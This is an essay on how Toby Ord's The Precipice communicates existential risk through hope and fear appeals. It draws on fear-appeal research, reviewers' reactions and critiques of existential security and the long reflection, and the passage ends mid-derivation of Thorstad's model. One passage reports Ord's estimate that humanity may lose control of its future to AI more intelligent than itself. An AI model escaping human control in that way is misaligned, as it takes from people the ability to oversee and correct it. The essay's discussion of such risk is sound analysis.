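# Hope and fear in communicating existential risk: the path to safety in Toby Ord's The Precipice and its alternatives

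## Existential risk, fear appeals and hope appeals: the ideas needed first

Toby Ord is an Australian moral philosopher who was a senior research fellow at the University of Oxford when he published *The Precipice: Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity* in March 2020. The book is about the possibility that humanity loses its whole future through causes such as nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or advanced AI. Ord spent his early career on global poverty. He founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities, and helped start effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can. Ord (2020) wanted the book to reach "a diverse readership", so he removed the jargon and put the technical detail in endnotes and appendices.

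Ord puts the chance of such a catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, the odds of Russian roulette, as he told Richard Lofthouse in the interview *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* (2020). He does try to scare people to some extent, but he insists that the book is not pessimistic. He treats the danger as part of a longer journey in which humanity first gets itself to safety, then works out what it wants, then goes on to a future far better than the present. Psychologists can partly test whether this is a better way to talk about extinction than fear alone.

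### What counts as an existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the first careful definition of existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Ord defines it as a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

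Ord gives "potential" a fairly definite meaning. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *The Precipice* (2020), he asked listeners to picture the set of all the futures that people could still bring about by their choices. Some of those futures are extraordinarily good. An existential catastrophe permanently shrinks the set to a few poor ones. Extinction does this because it leaves no one to choose. After an unrecoverable collapse, some people survive but never rebuild civilisation. In a permanent dystopia, civilisation survives, but in a terrible and inescapable form, "with little or no value" in Ord's words.

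Existential catastrophes differ from ordinary disasters, even enormous ones, because they are permanent. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of the people in Europe and perhaps one in ten worldwide, but civilisation carried on, so by this definition it was not an existential catastrophe. Bostrom says a Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade would not be one either, because although it would be extremely horrible, humanity could eventually recover.

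This strictness makes it harder to communicate risk to the public. The astronomer Martin Rees estimated in 2003 that civilisation had a one in two chance of collapsing, which sounds much gloomier than Ord's one in six. But Ord told Lofthouse that Rees was including collapses from which civilisation might recover. A newspaper reader who saw both numbers would have no way of knowing that they were estimates of different things.

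### Why the idea is hard to get across

One difficulty is that human extinction has never happened. Bostrom points out that people learned to handle danger by trial and error, from things that struck many times, such as wild animals, car accidents, earthquakes and epidemics. Nobody can learn from extinction this way, so he suspects that our collective fear is badly matched to the size of the threat.

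The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Yudkowsky (2008), writing about how people misjudge global risks, illustrates it with the letter R. Most people wrongly think that R is more often the first letter of an English word, as in "rope", than the third, as in "park", because words that start with R are easier to recall. *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (2019), on the website Arithmetic of Compassion, quotes a writer named Walsh who applies the heuristic to extinction. Walsh argues that people treat the threat of an asteroid as unreal, whatever the statistics are, because no human being has seen one heading for the planet.

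Ord gets around this by describing a near miss. In October 1962, a Soviet submarine captain off Cuba ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, and the commander of the flotilla, who happened to be aboard, talked him out of it. This is one of Ord's most vivid examples, but the disaster did not happen, and he told the Future of Life Institute that he guesses humanity would survive even a full-scale nuclear war.

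The lack of precedent also makes the probability estimates less reliable. A philosopher reviewing *The Precipice* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews noted that there is little hard evidence about unprecedented events, and that a sufficiently sceptical reader could arrive at one in a thousand instead of Ord's one in six. Ord has to ask readers to trust his judgement because he can't point to a death count, as an anti-smoking campaigner can.

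The length of time involved is another difficulty. Ord admits that he was slow to turn from present suffering to the distant future, which was "so much less visceral". He compares humanity to an adolescent: a typical species lasts about a million years, and ours is about 200,000 years old. On that scale, a government that plans two elections ahead is like a teenager who thinks about the next eight hours. Ord believes most people just aren't thinking about future lives, not that they would say those lives matter less if asked. Citing huge numbers doesn't help much either. An older argument holds that even a tiny cut in extinction risk is worth a great deal because the future might hold 10³⁰ people, and Ord says he always found it a bit like a trick.

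The last difficulty, which may be the most serious for persuasion, is that a person can do almost nothing to protect herself. Someone who fears measles can get a vaccine, but there is no equivalent for someone who fears nuclear war. Bostrom calls a reduction in existential risk a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits regardless of who contributes, so each person and country has a reason to let others contribute instead. A citizen can vote, donate or change career, but doing so will hardly affect her own safety.

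### Two ways to describe one danger

Framing is the choice of which aspects of a matter to put forward. It can change how people respond even when the facts stay the same. Suppose a campaigner wants governments to spend more on preventing biological weapons. She has two facts, both from Ord's conversation with Lofthouse in 2020: his estimate of one in thirty for an engineered pandemic that destroys humanity's future within a century, and the $1.4 million annual budget of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. She might write this:

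> A man-made plague could kill everyone you love and everyone who would have come after them. The chance that one ends our future this century is about one in thirty. The treaty against biological weapons gets $1.4 million a year. If governments do not pay for real safeguards, there will be no second chance.

Or she might write this:

> Humanity could have millions of generations ahead of it, enough time to end disease and poverty. The chance that a man-made plague ends that future this century is about one in thirty. The treaty against biological weapons gets $1.4 million a year. If governments pay for real safeguards, we can get past this danger.

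The estimate, the budget and the request are the same in both messages. The first is a fear appeal, a message meant to persuade people by describing the harm that will follow if they do not act. Public health campaigns often use fear appeals, and *Appeal to fear in health care* gives the example of pictures of damaged lungs. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, which tested such messages about alcohol, describes how a fear appeal is supposed to work. A person reads about a threat and feels afraid. To stop the fear, she does what the message says will avert the threat.

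The second message is a hope appeal, which is meant to persuade people by describing a good outcome as achievable. It still states the one-in-thirty risk. Without that, the message would be cheerful but would not count as risk communication.

In practice, fear appeals and hope appeals overlap. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* defines a fear appeal as a message that presents a significant threat *and* recommends effective action against it, so even a textbook fear appeal contains some hope. Ord's opening pages describe a "vast and extraordinary adulthood" awaiting humanity and, a few paragraphs later, the likelihood of losing it forever. This overlap makes experiments harder to interpret. When researchers report that a hopeful text was more effective than a fearful one, the reason may be the future it described, the feeling it produced,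 or how much it told people about what would work.

### Threat and efficacy

Researchers who study fear appeals separate what a message leads people to believe about the danger from what it leads them to believe about the remedy. For example, a student might pick up a leaflet at a clinic about the vaccine against HPV, a common sexually transmitted virus that can cause cancer.

She may believe that the cancers are dreadful (severity) and that she could well catch the virus (susceptibility). Together, these beliefs make up what researchers call threat, as *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* explains in summarizing the theory. She may also believe that the vaccine prevents infection (response efficacy) and that she can get it, because the clinic is near and she can afford the dose (self-efficacy). Those two beliefs make up efficacy. Any of the four beliefs can be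 missing. A frightened student who knows the vaccine works will still go without it if she thinks she cannot pay. According to the leading theory, people who feel a strong threat and little efficacy tend to manage their fear instead of the danger, by looking away or telling themselves the danger is exaggerated.

Of the same four beliefs, severity is the easiest to establish for an existential risk. It is as high as it can be, and nobody needs persuading that extinction would be bad for the people alive when it happened. Susceptibility is harder, because a one in thirty chance over a century does not feel like a personal threat. Even experts are uncertain about response efficacy, such as whether a better-funded treaty would stop a determined government. Self-efficacy is close to zero for most readers. Ord writes that the greatest risks come from human action and "can be addressed by human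 action". This supports response efficacy for the species as a whole, but it gives an individual reader little to do.

So a writer on extinction who copies a successful vaccination campaign may be copying something that worked because there was a vaccine.

### What a message can change

People who say that a message "works" may have quite different things in mind. At least five outcomes need keeping apart:

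- awareness: a person knows that the risk exists;
- risk perception: how likely or how serious she judges it to be, as measured in a survey;
- support for a policy: she favours, say, more money for the treaty;
- intention to act: she says that she will donate, write to a politician or vote on the issue;
- action: she does it.

A message can raise one of these without changing the next. Someone might finish the frightening text about plagues convinced that the danger is greater than she had thought and that no treaty will help. Her risk perception has gone up, but her support for the policy has not. The hopeful text might instead win her support for the treaty without changing her view of the odds, which would be enough for a campaigner who only wanted the money.

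This is not just a theoretical worry. In *When information security depends on font size*, researchers gave nearly 1,500 people different warnings about computer security, or no fear appeal at all. The groups differed in how afraid people were and in how firmly they intended to protect themselves. The researchers found no significant difference in how vulnerable people thought they were. (That does not prove that nothing moved, only that the study did not detect it.)

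The widest gap is between what people say and what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles on fear appeals for vaccines. The messages often improved attitudes and intentions, with larger effects on attitudes. Only one study measured behaviour. Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus vaccination, with or without a fear appeal, and found no difference in how many got the vaccine. One null result is weak evidence, but it is striking that almost all the researchers relied on questionnaires when vaccinations are easy to count. The temptation to rely on questionnaires is greater for existential risk, which has no single act like vaccination to count.

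### Control groups and effect sizes

To find out whether a message changed anything, researchers randomly assign people either to read it or to be in a control group, which reads nothing or a text on an unrelated subject. The control group's answers show what people would have said without reading the message.

Some experiments compare a hopeful text directly with a fearful one, without a control group. This can mislead, because the same gap can arise in different ways. For example, support for a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100, might average 54 among people who read the hopeful text and 50 among those who read the fearful one. If a control group averaged 50, the hopeful text raised support and the fearful one had no effect, but if it averaged 54, the fearful text lowered support and the hopeful one had no effect. In the study of security warnings, people who saw the mildest warning scored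 slightly lower on every measure than people who saw no fear appeal. This hints that a fear appeal can lower scores, though the difference was small enough to be chance.

Four points on one scale cannot be compared with half a point on another, so researchers often convert the gap into an effect size called *d*:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. If it is 20 points in the example, then *d* = 4/20 = 0.2, which researchers usually call small. A *d* of 0.5 is medium. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the message will score higher than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 56 times in 100 at *d* = 0.2 and about 64 times at *d* = 0.5, compared with 50 if the message has no effect. Most effects of a single short text on a political opinion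 should be modest, since everything else a person believes also shapes that opinion. A small effect may still be worth having if millions of people read the text and the effect persists after the survey.

### The question

Health professionals disagree about fear appeals, even though the remedy may be as simple as a single injection. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance believes they are ineffective. For extinction, it is even less clear whether a message built on safety and flourishing moves people more than one built on fear, and if so, on which of the five outcomes.

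No survey can settle whether the hopeful message is true. A leaflet that promises protection from a vaccine is useful only if the vaccine works. Ord promises that humanity can reach lasting safety and that something very good lies beyond it. He holds himself to a standard, writing that attention is scarce and that nobody should waste it on flawed narratives. If his promise is unsound, a more persuasive message is worse because it misleads more people.

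## How The Precipice tells its story

Ord begins *The Precipice* with the hundreds of millions of years that the Earth will remain habitable, rather than with the danger. In the first chapter, he goes back 200,000 years to explain how humanity came to have a future worth protecting.

Ord writes that a human alone in the wilderness would be nothing exceptional. People became powerful by cooperating, both within their band and across generations, as each generation inherited and improved on earlier discoveries. He identifies three jumps in this power. Farming, which began about 10,000 years ago, let the same land feed a hundred times as many people. The scientific method came about 400 years ago, and the Industrial Revolution about 200 years ago. By his figures, the share of people in extreme poverty has fallen from 19 in 20 before industrialisation to one in ten now, literacy has risen from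 one in ten to more than eight in ten, and life expectancy has more than doubled, to 72 years. He admits there were exceptions to this progress. For instance, early farmers worked harder and ate worse than foragers, and factories brought exploitation and carbon emissions.

Ord needs this history because it makes a good future look like a continuation of past progress and not just a wish. He quotes the historian Thomas Macaulay, who complained in 1830 that every generation believes it has seen the best days, and he puts the burden of proof on the pessimist. This argument is awkward for someone about to warn of extinction, because people have also predicted the end of the world many times and been wrong. Ord's reply, which he gave to the Future of Life Institute, is that a long record of survival is reassuring only about dangers that have not been growing. Humanity has lived with asteroids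 for 2,000 centuries but with nuclear weapons for less than one.

Ord thinks the story of progress and the story of risk belong together, although some people hear the first as cheerful and the second as gloomy, and assume that one must undercut the other. He says that if the trends pointed to a dreary future, he would not be that concerned about losing it. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves*, he likewise says that the vision of a vast and wonderful future inspires him to think about the risks.

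He describes that future partly by its possible length. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, and some stars will burn for trillions. He also asks readers to remember the best moments of their own lives. He told the Future of Life Institute that he would trade hundreds or perhaps thousands of his ordinary moments for more of these, and that he knows of no fundamental reason why people could not spend much more of their lives at such peaks. This is probably the more effective appeal, because most people can remember a very good afternoon but hardly anyone can picture a trillion years.

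### Power without wisdom

The turning point in the story is 16 July 1945, when American scientists tested the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert. Ord counts this as a fourth great transition, when the danger humanity posed to itself overtook the danger from nature.

Ord took the diagnosis from Carl Sagan, the American astronomer and science writer who helped work out in the 1980s how smoke from a nuclear war could chill the planet. Sagan thought people had become powerful "without becoming commensurately wise". Ord opens his first chapter with a passage in which Sagan imagines the same thing happening on many planets, where intelligent creatures evolve, discover science and build devices that could destroy them. Some set limits and pass safely through a "time of perils", and others perish. *The Precipice* has the same plot but follows only life on Earth.

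By wisdom Ord means the ability to make good decisions about humanity's future, which includes having institutions that keep countries from endangering one another. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he says that humanity's power has grown exponentially on many measures, but its wisdom or institutional ability has done so on few. It is hard to say how to measure wisdom, though. Ord's own first chapter lists moral gains, such as the recognition of the rights of women, children and minorities and the turn against violence, which a reader could fairly count as wisdom. His wording, that wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all", allows for some growth of this kind.

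The contrast affects the tone as well as the argument. Ord blames a lack of wisdom rather than technology, and he says outright that he is not telling a morality tale about hubris and a fall. He advises against trying to slow technology down, and points out that without it natural disasters would eventually end humanity. He presents humanity as an immature species that can still grow up, which lets him describe a serious fault without making it sound incurable.

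### A ledge and a teenager

Ord calls the period since 1945 the Precipice. He pictures human history as a journey on foot through a wilderness. In the middle of the twentieth century, the travellers came over a high mountain pass and found that the only way forward was a crumbling ledge along a cliff.

Andy Fitch, interviewing Ord for the blog of the Los Angeles Review of Books, remarked that we normally tell children to stay away from a precipice. Ord replied that he meant a ledge to walk along, with rock on one side and a drop on the other, rather than a cliff edge one can and should back away from. People on a ledge have to keep going, carefully, towards firm ground. But Ord does not use this image consistently. In the introduction he writes that we can "pull back from the precipice", and later he mentions the time humanity has left to "pull back from the brink". People who know only the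 title will probably picture the edge. An experiment can test whether either image persuades people.

Ord expects the Precipice to last no more than a few centuries, since humanity will either reduce the risk or fail to survive it. He compares the period to the Enlightenment, as a named stretch of history that schoolchildren will one day study, and says it gives our time "immense meaning". He offers readers a part in something important, which is a different appeal from fear and not quite hope either. He calls protecting humanity one of the most noble purposes a person could take up, but adds that nobody has to give up everything else they hold dear.

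Ord also compares humanity to a reckless adolescent. He scales a species' typical lifespan down to eighty years, which makes humanity sixteen, "just old enough to get ourselves in serious trouble". Yet the book's opening paragraph puts humanity in its "earliest infancy". Both can be right because he is using different lifespans. Measured against a billion habitable years, the 200,000 so far come to about six days of an eighty-year life. The image of infancy draws attention to everything still to come, while adolescence emphasizes what is going wrong now. Adolescence is also a gentler image than the cliff, because most teenagers survive their teens. It is less comforting in that adults set limits for teenagers and nobody does so for humanity, a point John Gibbons made in the Irish Times.

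### "Almost entirely within humanity's control"

In October 2019, a few months before the book came out, Ord gave a talk at EA Global London, a conference for effective altruists. He said that illness or war may strike down a person, but that humanity's future is "almost entirely within humanity's control".

Ord uses the fossil record to estimate that the total natural risk is no more than about one in 10,000 per century. He judges the risk from existing human causes, such as nuclear weapons and climate change, to be about 30 times larger, and the risk from emerging technology to be about 50 times larger again. Multiplying these figures gives 0.003 for existing human causes and 0.15 for emerging technology, which is roughly his one in six estimate of total existential risk over the next century. On these estimates, nearly all of the danger comes from things people do and could do differently.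 In the terms of fear-appeal research, this is an argument for response efficacy, the belief that action would work.

Causing a danger doesn't guarantee being able to control it. No driver can end a traffic jam, even though drivers cause them. Ord acknowledged the problem when he told the Future of Life Institute that the game would not be very hard if humanity were a single player, but that a country which holds back may just watch others run ahead. A critic in the Australian Book Review argued that regulation will run into the same trouble whenever it stands in the way of profit or national interest, so the choices are harder than Ord admits. David Atkinson, an Anglican bishop reviewing the book for the Church Times, objected that Ord treats humanity as one coherent agent and finds little space for "sin and selfishness and stupidity". It is true that humanity controls its future, in about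 the sense that it could end war tomorrow, but this doesn't tell anyone what to do.

Ord proposes a three-phase plan for humanity. The first phase is to reach existential security, which he describes as a place of safety where risk is low and stays low. This requires defusing particular threats and building norms and institutions that permanently limit the risk from new ones. The second is the long reflection, when people would have time to work out which future is best. The third is to bring that future about.

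He told Fitch that the reflection might last for centuries and would be a public conversation that people could join or ignore. Participants might discuss how to govern settlements on other planets, or whether humans should stay alike or change their bodies in different ways. He thinks moral philosophers are poorly prepared for this because they have mostly studied wrong actions and bad outcomes, and have much less to say about which of two splendid futures is better.

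As storytelling, the phases of Ord's plan let him postpone the argument about utopia. He told the Future of Life Institute that the plan is there partly to show that we do not have to solve everything now or discover the fundamental nature of goodness. A socialist and a Catholic who would never agree on the best possible world can still agree to get humanity to safety. The plan also makes today's job look finite, which should help a reader who feels overwhelmed. How well the plan works as storytelling is a separate matter from whether lasting safety is achievable and whether a long reflection is possible or even desirable, which are both disputed.

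### Five reasons to care

Ord gives five separate moral foundations for protecting humanity, and says that a reader who accepts any one of them has reason enough.

The most obvious argument for reducing existential risk is rooted in the present. In almost any realistic catastrophe, the people alive at the time would die early and watch the downfall of everything they cared about. This argument can reach someone who says the far future is none of her business, since the victims might be her own children. But it doesn't support Ord's view, which Chivers (2020) explains in *How close is humanity to destroying itself*, that a disaster which kills everyone is vastly worse than one which kills 99 per cent because it shuts down the whole future. A person who cares only about the present would see the two as nearly equally bad, and might think the money is better spent on preventing a smaller but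 far more likely pandemic.

The future is the foundation that moves Ord most. Economists sometimes give events less weight merely because they happen later, and Ord tries to show how odd this is. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, an older brother matters more than a younger one. The same rate makes an event 10,000 years away about 21,000 times as important as an identical event 11,000 years away (1.01 to the power of 1,000), though hardly anyone feels any difference between the two. This foundation suits people who already think that distance makes no moral difference, including Ord's fellow effective altruists. It also suits environmentalists, who are used to thinking that nobody should do permanent damage for a passing benefit.

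The argument from the past is the least familiar of the five and perhaps the cleverest for a general audience. A hundred billion people built our world. They are dead, so we can't return the favour, but we can do the same for later generations by handing on what we were left. Ord borrows from Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician whom conservatives often claim as a founder. *Ethics of existential risk*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Burke's description of society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. Extinction would also destroy every cathedral and temple and every poem in every language. Someone who dislikes grand plans for improving the world, and who would never multiply a probability by a population, may still feel strongly that we mustn't be the generation that loses it all. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that people in the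 humanities find the purely numerical argument "actively alarming", and this argument gives them another reason to care about extinction.

Ord's fourth foundation is virtue. We call a person imprudent if he risks his whole life for an evening's fun, and Ord thinks we can judge humanity the same way. He compares this to how people ask whether a trade deal is in America's interest, as if America were one person. The argument should appeal to readers who think about character more than consequences. But it depends on treating humanity as a single agent, so anyone who shares Atkinson's objection will find it strained.

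The fifth, cosmic significance, starts from the possibility that Earth is the only place in the universe with intelligent life. If so, humans are the universe's only chance to understand itself. Ord credits Sagan, Martin Rees and the physicist Max Tegmark with versions of this. The argument naturally appeals to people who love astronomy, but it rests on a guess that may be false. Gibbons was put off by the "human exceptionalism" and wanted more humility.

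Some people fall outside all five. At the London conference the interviewer, Nathan Labenz, mentioned those who say humans should go extinct and leave the Earth to the plants and animals. Ord said there was "a little" in the book for them, depending on how they had reached that view. Elsewhere he argues that the brightening sun will end complex life in about a billion years, and that only humans could prevent it. This reply is unlikely to persuade someone upset about what is happening to forests this century. Ord said he had not gone through a list of everything everyone believes, and had kept to arguments he found compelling himself.

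Offering several independent reasons is persuasive, but the reasons do not all support the same future. A traditionalist who wants to preserve the cathedrals may be dismayed to learn that Ord thinks humanity's descendants will probably not be *Homo sapiens* unless people work hard to stay that way. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that he did not want this possibility to distract readers, who might think "who cares about that future" if it belongs to some other kind of being. He prefers to stress that such changes will happen only if people choose them.

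### What Ord was trying to do

While writing *The Precipice*, Ord told the philosopher Will MacAskill in *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord (2018)* that effective altruists had some "bad framings" of existential risk. Talk of 10⁵³ possible future people made it sound like a strange idea for mathematicians. He thought his parents and grandparents could worry about it too, and his parents had marched against nuclear weapons. He chose a general publisher over an academic one to reach more people.

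At the London conference, Labenz said he had noticed "a striking amount of emotional language for a philosopher". Ord answered that he wanted the case to be compelling and, "in retrospect, obvious". He hoped people would finish the book believing they had always thought so. For the talk he had picked the framings that seem natural, and he described the book as more of a middle ground, with more numbers.

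He was more critical of his own side when the book came out in 2020. He said effective altruists had often argued from very small probabilities of very large benefits, which convinces some people but leaves others completely unconvinced. He said they had also been contrarian, himself included, in telling people who cared about global poverty that something else might matter even more. He thought both habits had kept the idea from convincing as many people as it could.

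Ord's giving fits the less contrarian approach. He told the conference that all his earnings from the book would go to organisations working on the long-term future, while he went on donating from his salary to global health. He also said that effective altruism would be much worse if it specialised in one cause.

The physical book is a compromise between two audiences. Ord said in 2020 that 49 per cent of it is endnotes and appendices, and called this his trick for writing two books in one. He advised keeping a second bookmark in the notes. Atkinson counts 240 pages of text and about 200 of appendices, notes and bibliography, which is close to Ord's figure.

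The drawback of making a case feel obvious is that a reader who thinks she has always believed something has little reason to check it. Ord has also moved many of the qualifications to pages she may never open. The notes can even persuade people who do not study them. *The Precipice Book Review*, a reader's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Ord's numbers were "not picked out of thin air", since half the book consists of appendices with expert analysis. Ord told the London audience that he did not expect all readers to arrive at his probabilities from the evidence he presents. He said the one in six comes largely from his own beliefs about engineered pandemics, AI and unknown threats.

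### The frightening half of the message

Ord is optimistic, but he frightens people on purpose. He estimates that existential risk was about one in a hundred in the twentieth century, even with its nuclear stand-offs, and is one in six this century. He expects the next century to be worse if humanity carries on as it is.

Ord gives numbers because words are too vague. "A grave risk of human extinction", he points out, could mean anything from 1 per cent to 99 per cent. He also compares the risk to Russian roulette, which is harder to skim past than "17 per cent". The comparison is memorable but a little misleading, because someone playing with a six-chamber revolver knows the odds. In the passage about the ledge, Ord says that we do not know how likely we are to fall.

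AI is the largest part of the estimate, at one in ten. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he gets this figure from about a 50 per cent chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century, and about a 20 per cent chance that humanity then loses control of its future. Both inputs are judgements. According to the reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, the total of one in six already assumes a serious collective effort to avoid catastrophe, and Ord's estimate without that effort is one in three. The one in six therefore includes some hope about how people will respond, though this is rarely mentioned when the figure is quoted.

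The stories are frightening too. Chivers, who had written a book on a similar subject, was struck by one he had never heard. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American captain on Okinawa received orders to launch nuclear missiles and refused. He then sent two men to a neighbouring launch centre with orders to shoot the lieutenant there if he tried to launch his missiles. Chivers tells this as fact, while Wiblin and colleagues describe it as something an airman claims to have witnessed. A reviewer for Professional Security, a trade magazine, thought a page with no story was arguably the "most frightening of all". On that page Ord asks what scientists in 1930 would have listed as the coming century's existential risks, a list that would have missed most of them.

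Ord also makes the neglect seem absurd by comparing it with everyday things. The body that oversees the ban on biological weapons has only four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. He wants the world to spend more on protecting its future than on ice cream. These comparisons are more likely to make people indignant than afraid, and unlike the Russian roulette comparison, they have an obvious remedy, which is to spend more.

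Ord is reassuring in places. He doubts that a nuclear war would end humanity, and he puts the existential risk from climate change at about one in a thousand over the century. But the publisher's description, which prospective buyers would see on a bookseller's website, is a fairly standard fear appeal. It warns that without quick action "it will soon be too late", and promises the steps that will ensure our generation is not the last.

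### How readers took the mixture

Reviewers noticed the book's hopefulness. Chivers wrote in the Spectator that it was "not a gloomy book" and found Ord's hope infectious, along with his "horrified wonder" at how close people had come to disaster. Atkinson called it "worrying, but determinedly hopeful". A reviewer from outside effective altruism found it full of "bittersweet optimism" despite the title, and a Christian reader's review, Think Theology's *Are We Standing on the Precipice*, described it as "extraordinarily optimistic". The New Yorker's *How Close Is Humanity to the Edge* (2020) contrasted Ord with doomsday preppers, who on some level seem to relish the thought of society breaking down.

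They were less sure that he had earned it. Atkinson found the account of the risks very persuasive and the path forward less so. Chivers thought the prescriptions "at times (perhaps unavoidably) woolly", with much talk of prudence but little about how it becomes global action. Gibbons, the harshest, called Ord a "defiant Utopian" and attributed some of the main conclusions to "earnest wishful thinking". As an environmental journalist, he was also unconvinced that pandemics and AI might be much more dangerous than climate change. So at least two sympathetic reviewers accepted the threat but doubted the remedy, the combination that fear-appeal researchers worry about. Ord's vision of the far future did little to address those doubts, because these reviewers wanted more detail about the next few decades.

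Reviewers also tended to repeat the book's vivid comparisons. Chivers, Gibbons, and Wiblin and colleagues all repeated the one with McDonald's. Chivers and Think Theology both repeated the one with Russian roulette, as did the philosopher Theron Pummer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. None of these reviewers said much about the duty to the dead, and only Atkinson described the long reflection. The sample is tiny, and reviewers like striking facts. Still, people who read only the reviews would have learned that the book was hopeful and remembered the comparisons with Russian roulette and McDonald's.

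Ord's manner and position seem to have mattered too. In *Why you should read Toby Ord’s new book on existential catastrophes*, the philosopher Boudry (2020) admitted that he would probably have dismissed talk of extinction as "sensationalist doomsday prophesying" if it had come from anyone else. The reader on the Effective Altruism Forum found the one-in-six estimate more shocking because a mainstream academic had stated it so calmly. If such reactions are common, the same story could have a different effect when someone else tells it.

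The book's timing makes its reception harder to interpret. It came out in Britain on 5 March 2020, as COVID-19 was spreading. Raines (2020), in *How to avoid extinction*, thought lockdown was either a very good or a very bad time to read it. Undark's *Book Review The Precipice* (2020) describes reading about the next million years in the middle of such a year as "somewhat surreal". Wiblin and colleagues report that an extract about diseases like COVID-19 was the most read article on the Guardian's American site on launch day. That is good evidence that the book reached people, but the part about pandemics drew them, in a week when they were already frightened of one.

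None of this measures how the book affected its readers. Reviewers are not typical readers, and several of these were sympathetic before they started. Wiblin had known Ord for eight years and says he owes Ord his career. Someone who finished *The Precipice* in April 2020 and gave money to pandemic research may have been moved by the prospect of a billion good years, by the comparison to Russian roulette, or by news of the pandemic. A proper test would compare readers with a control group and with a third group given the same facts without the hopeful vision of the future, to show whether the hope made any difference.

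## Are the promises sound? Existential security and the long reflection examined

In his hopeful story, Ord promises existential security and then a long reflection on which future to choose. Critics have attacked both promises since 2020, and some of them share most of his moral outlook.

### Fires and sprinklers

Ord divides the work of reaching existential security into preserving humanity's potential, which means surviving immediate dangers, and protecting it, which means building safeguards that will still work against dangers nobody has thought of yet. He told Wiblin and colleagues that a well-coordinated humanity would put out the fires and then install alarms and sprinklers. His policy advice in 2020 included both kinds of work. Renewing New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, addressed an immediate danger. Requiring every company that makes DNA to order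 to screen its orders for dangerous pathogens is closer to a lasting safeguard, because the rule could keep working long after the people who wrote it had retired.

The term "existential security" is slightly older than the book. MacAskill used it in a 2018 podcast interview, and people had discussed similar ideas under other names before that. Soon after *The Precipice* came out, Nathan Alexander Sears used the same term for something different, an approach to security policy that puts humanity's survival at its centre.

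Ord asks for less than MacAskill, who wanted extinction risk brought down "basically to zero". Ord calls zero an impossible target and thinks attempts to reach it might backfire. He also sums up the goal as making it "impossible to fail". This overstates his own idea, since he accepts that some risk may remain in every century, and a campaigner who repeated the phrase would be promising too much.

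### How low is low enough

If humanity reduced existential risk to 1 per cent a century and held it there, it would last about 100 centuries on average. Ord points out that these 10,000 years are only 5 per cent of the time humanity has already survived. The chance of surviving all of the first 100 centuries would be 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving 1,000 would be about one in 23,000.

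Now suppose that the risk starts at 1 per cent and falls by a tenth each century, to 0.9 per cent, then 0.81 per cent, and so on. The chance of never suffering a catastrophe is

(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 0.9046

That is better than 90 per cent, however many centuries pass. It may look like a trick, because people face some danger in every century for ever. But the dangers add up to very little:

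0.01 + 0.009 + 0.0081 + … = 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.10

The chance of at least one catastrophe is at most the sum of the separate chances, which is 10 per cent. It is slightly lower, at 9.54 per cent, because a later century's risk matters only if humanity survives to face it. Ord calls this total a risk budget, which each generation should use sparingly because nobody can add to it.

A falling risk isn't always enough, though. Suppose the risk is 1 per cent in the first century, half of 1 per cent in the second, and 1 per cent divided by n in century n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit, so the chance of surviving for ever is nil. In practice this hardly matters, because the sum grows so slowly that humanity would still have about an 87 per cent chance of lasting a million centuries, and it would take roughly 10³⁰ centuries for the chance to drop to a half.

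The risk doesn't have to fall for ever, either, if it is small enough. A constant risk of one in 100 trillion a year adds up to about 1 per cent over a trillion years. At the London conference, Ord mentioned a constant risk of one in a million per century, which would give humanity about a million centuries on average. He said he thought people could do better.

The arithmetic is sound, but the starting point of 1 per cent is optimistic, since Ord puts this century's risk at one in six. If the risk started at one in six and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have only about a 17 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. If it halved each century, the chance would be about 70 per cent. Most of the work lies in quickly getting the risk down to 1 per cent.

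### Why the stakes depend on later centuries

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks it is often wrong to assume, as seems obvious, that the more dangerous this century is, the more it is worth doing to make it safer. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), his working paper for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, extends a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to show why. He published a later version as *High risk, low reward* (2023) in *Philosophy and Public Affairs*.

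In the simplest model, every century of human existence is worth the same amount, v, and humanity runs the same risk of extinction, r, in every century. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

This comes to only four centuries' worth of value if r is 20 per cent, but almost a thousand centuries' worth if r is 0.1 per cent.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and has no effect on later centuries. Humanity's chance of getting through this century rises by f × r. Getting through is worth v for this century plus the expected value of everything after it, which together make v/r. So the gain is

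f × r × v/r = f × v

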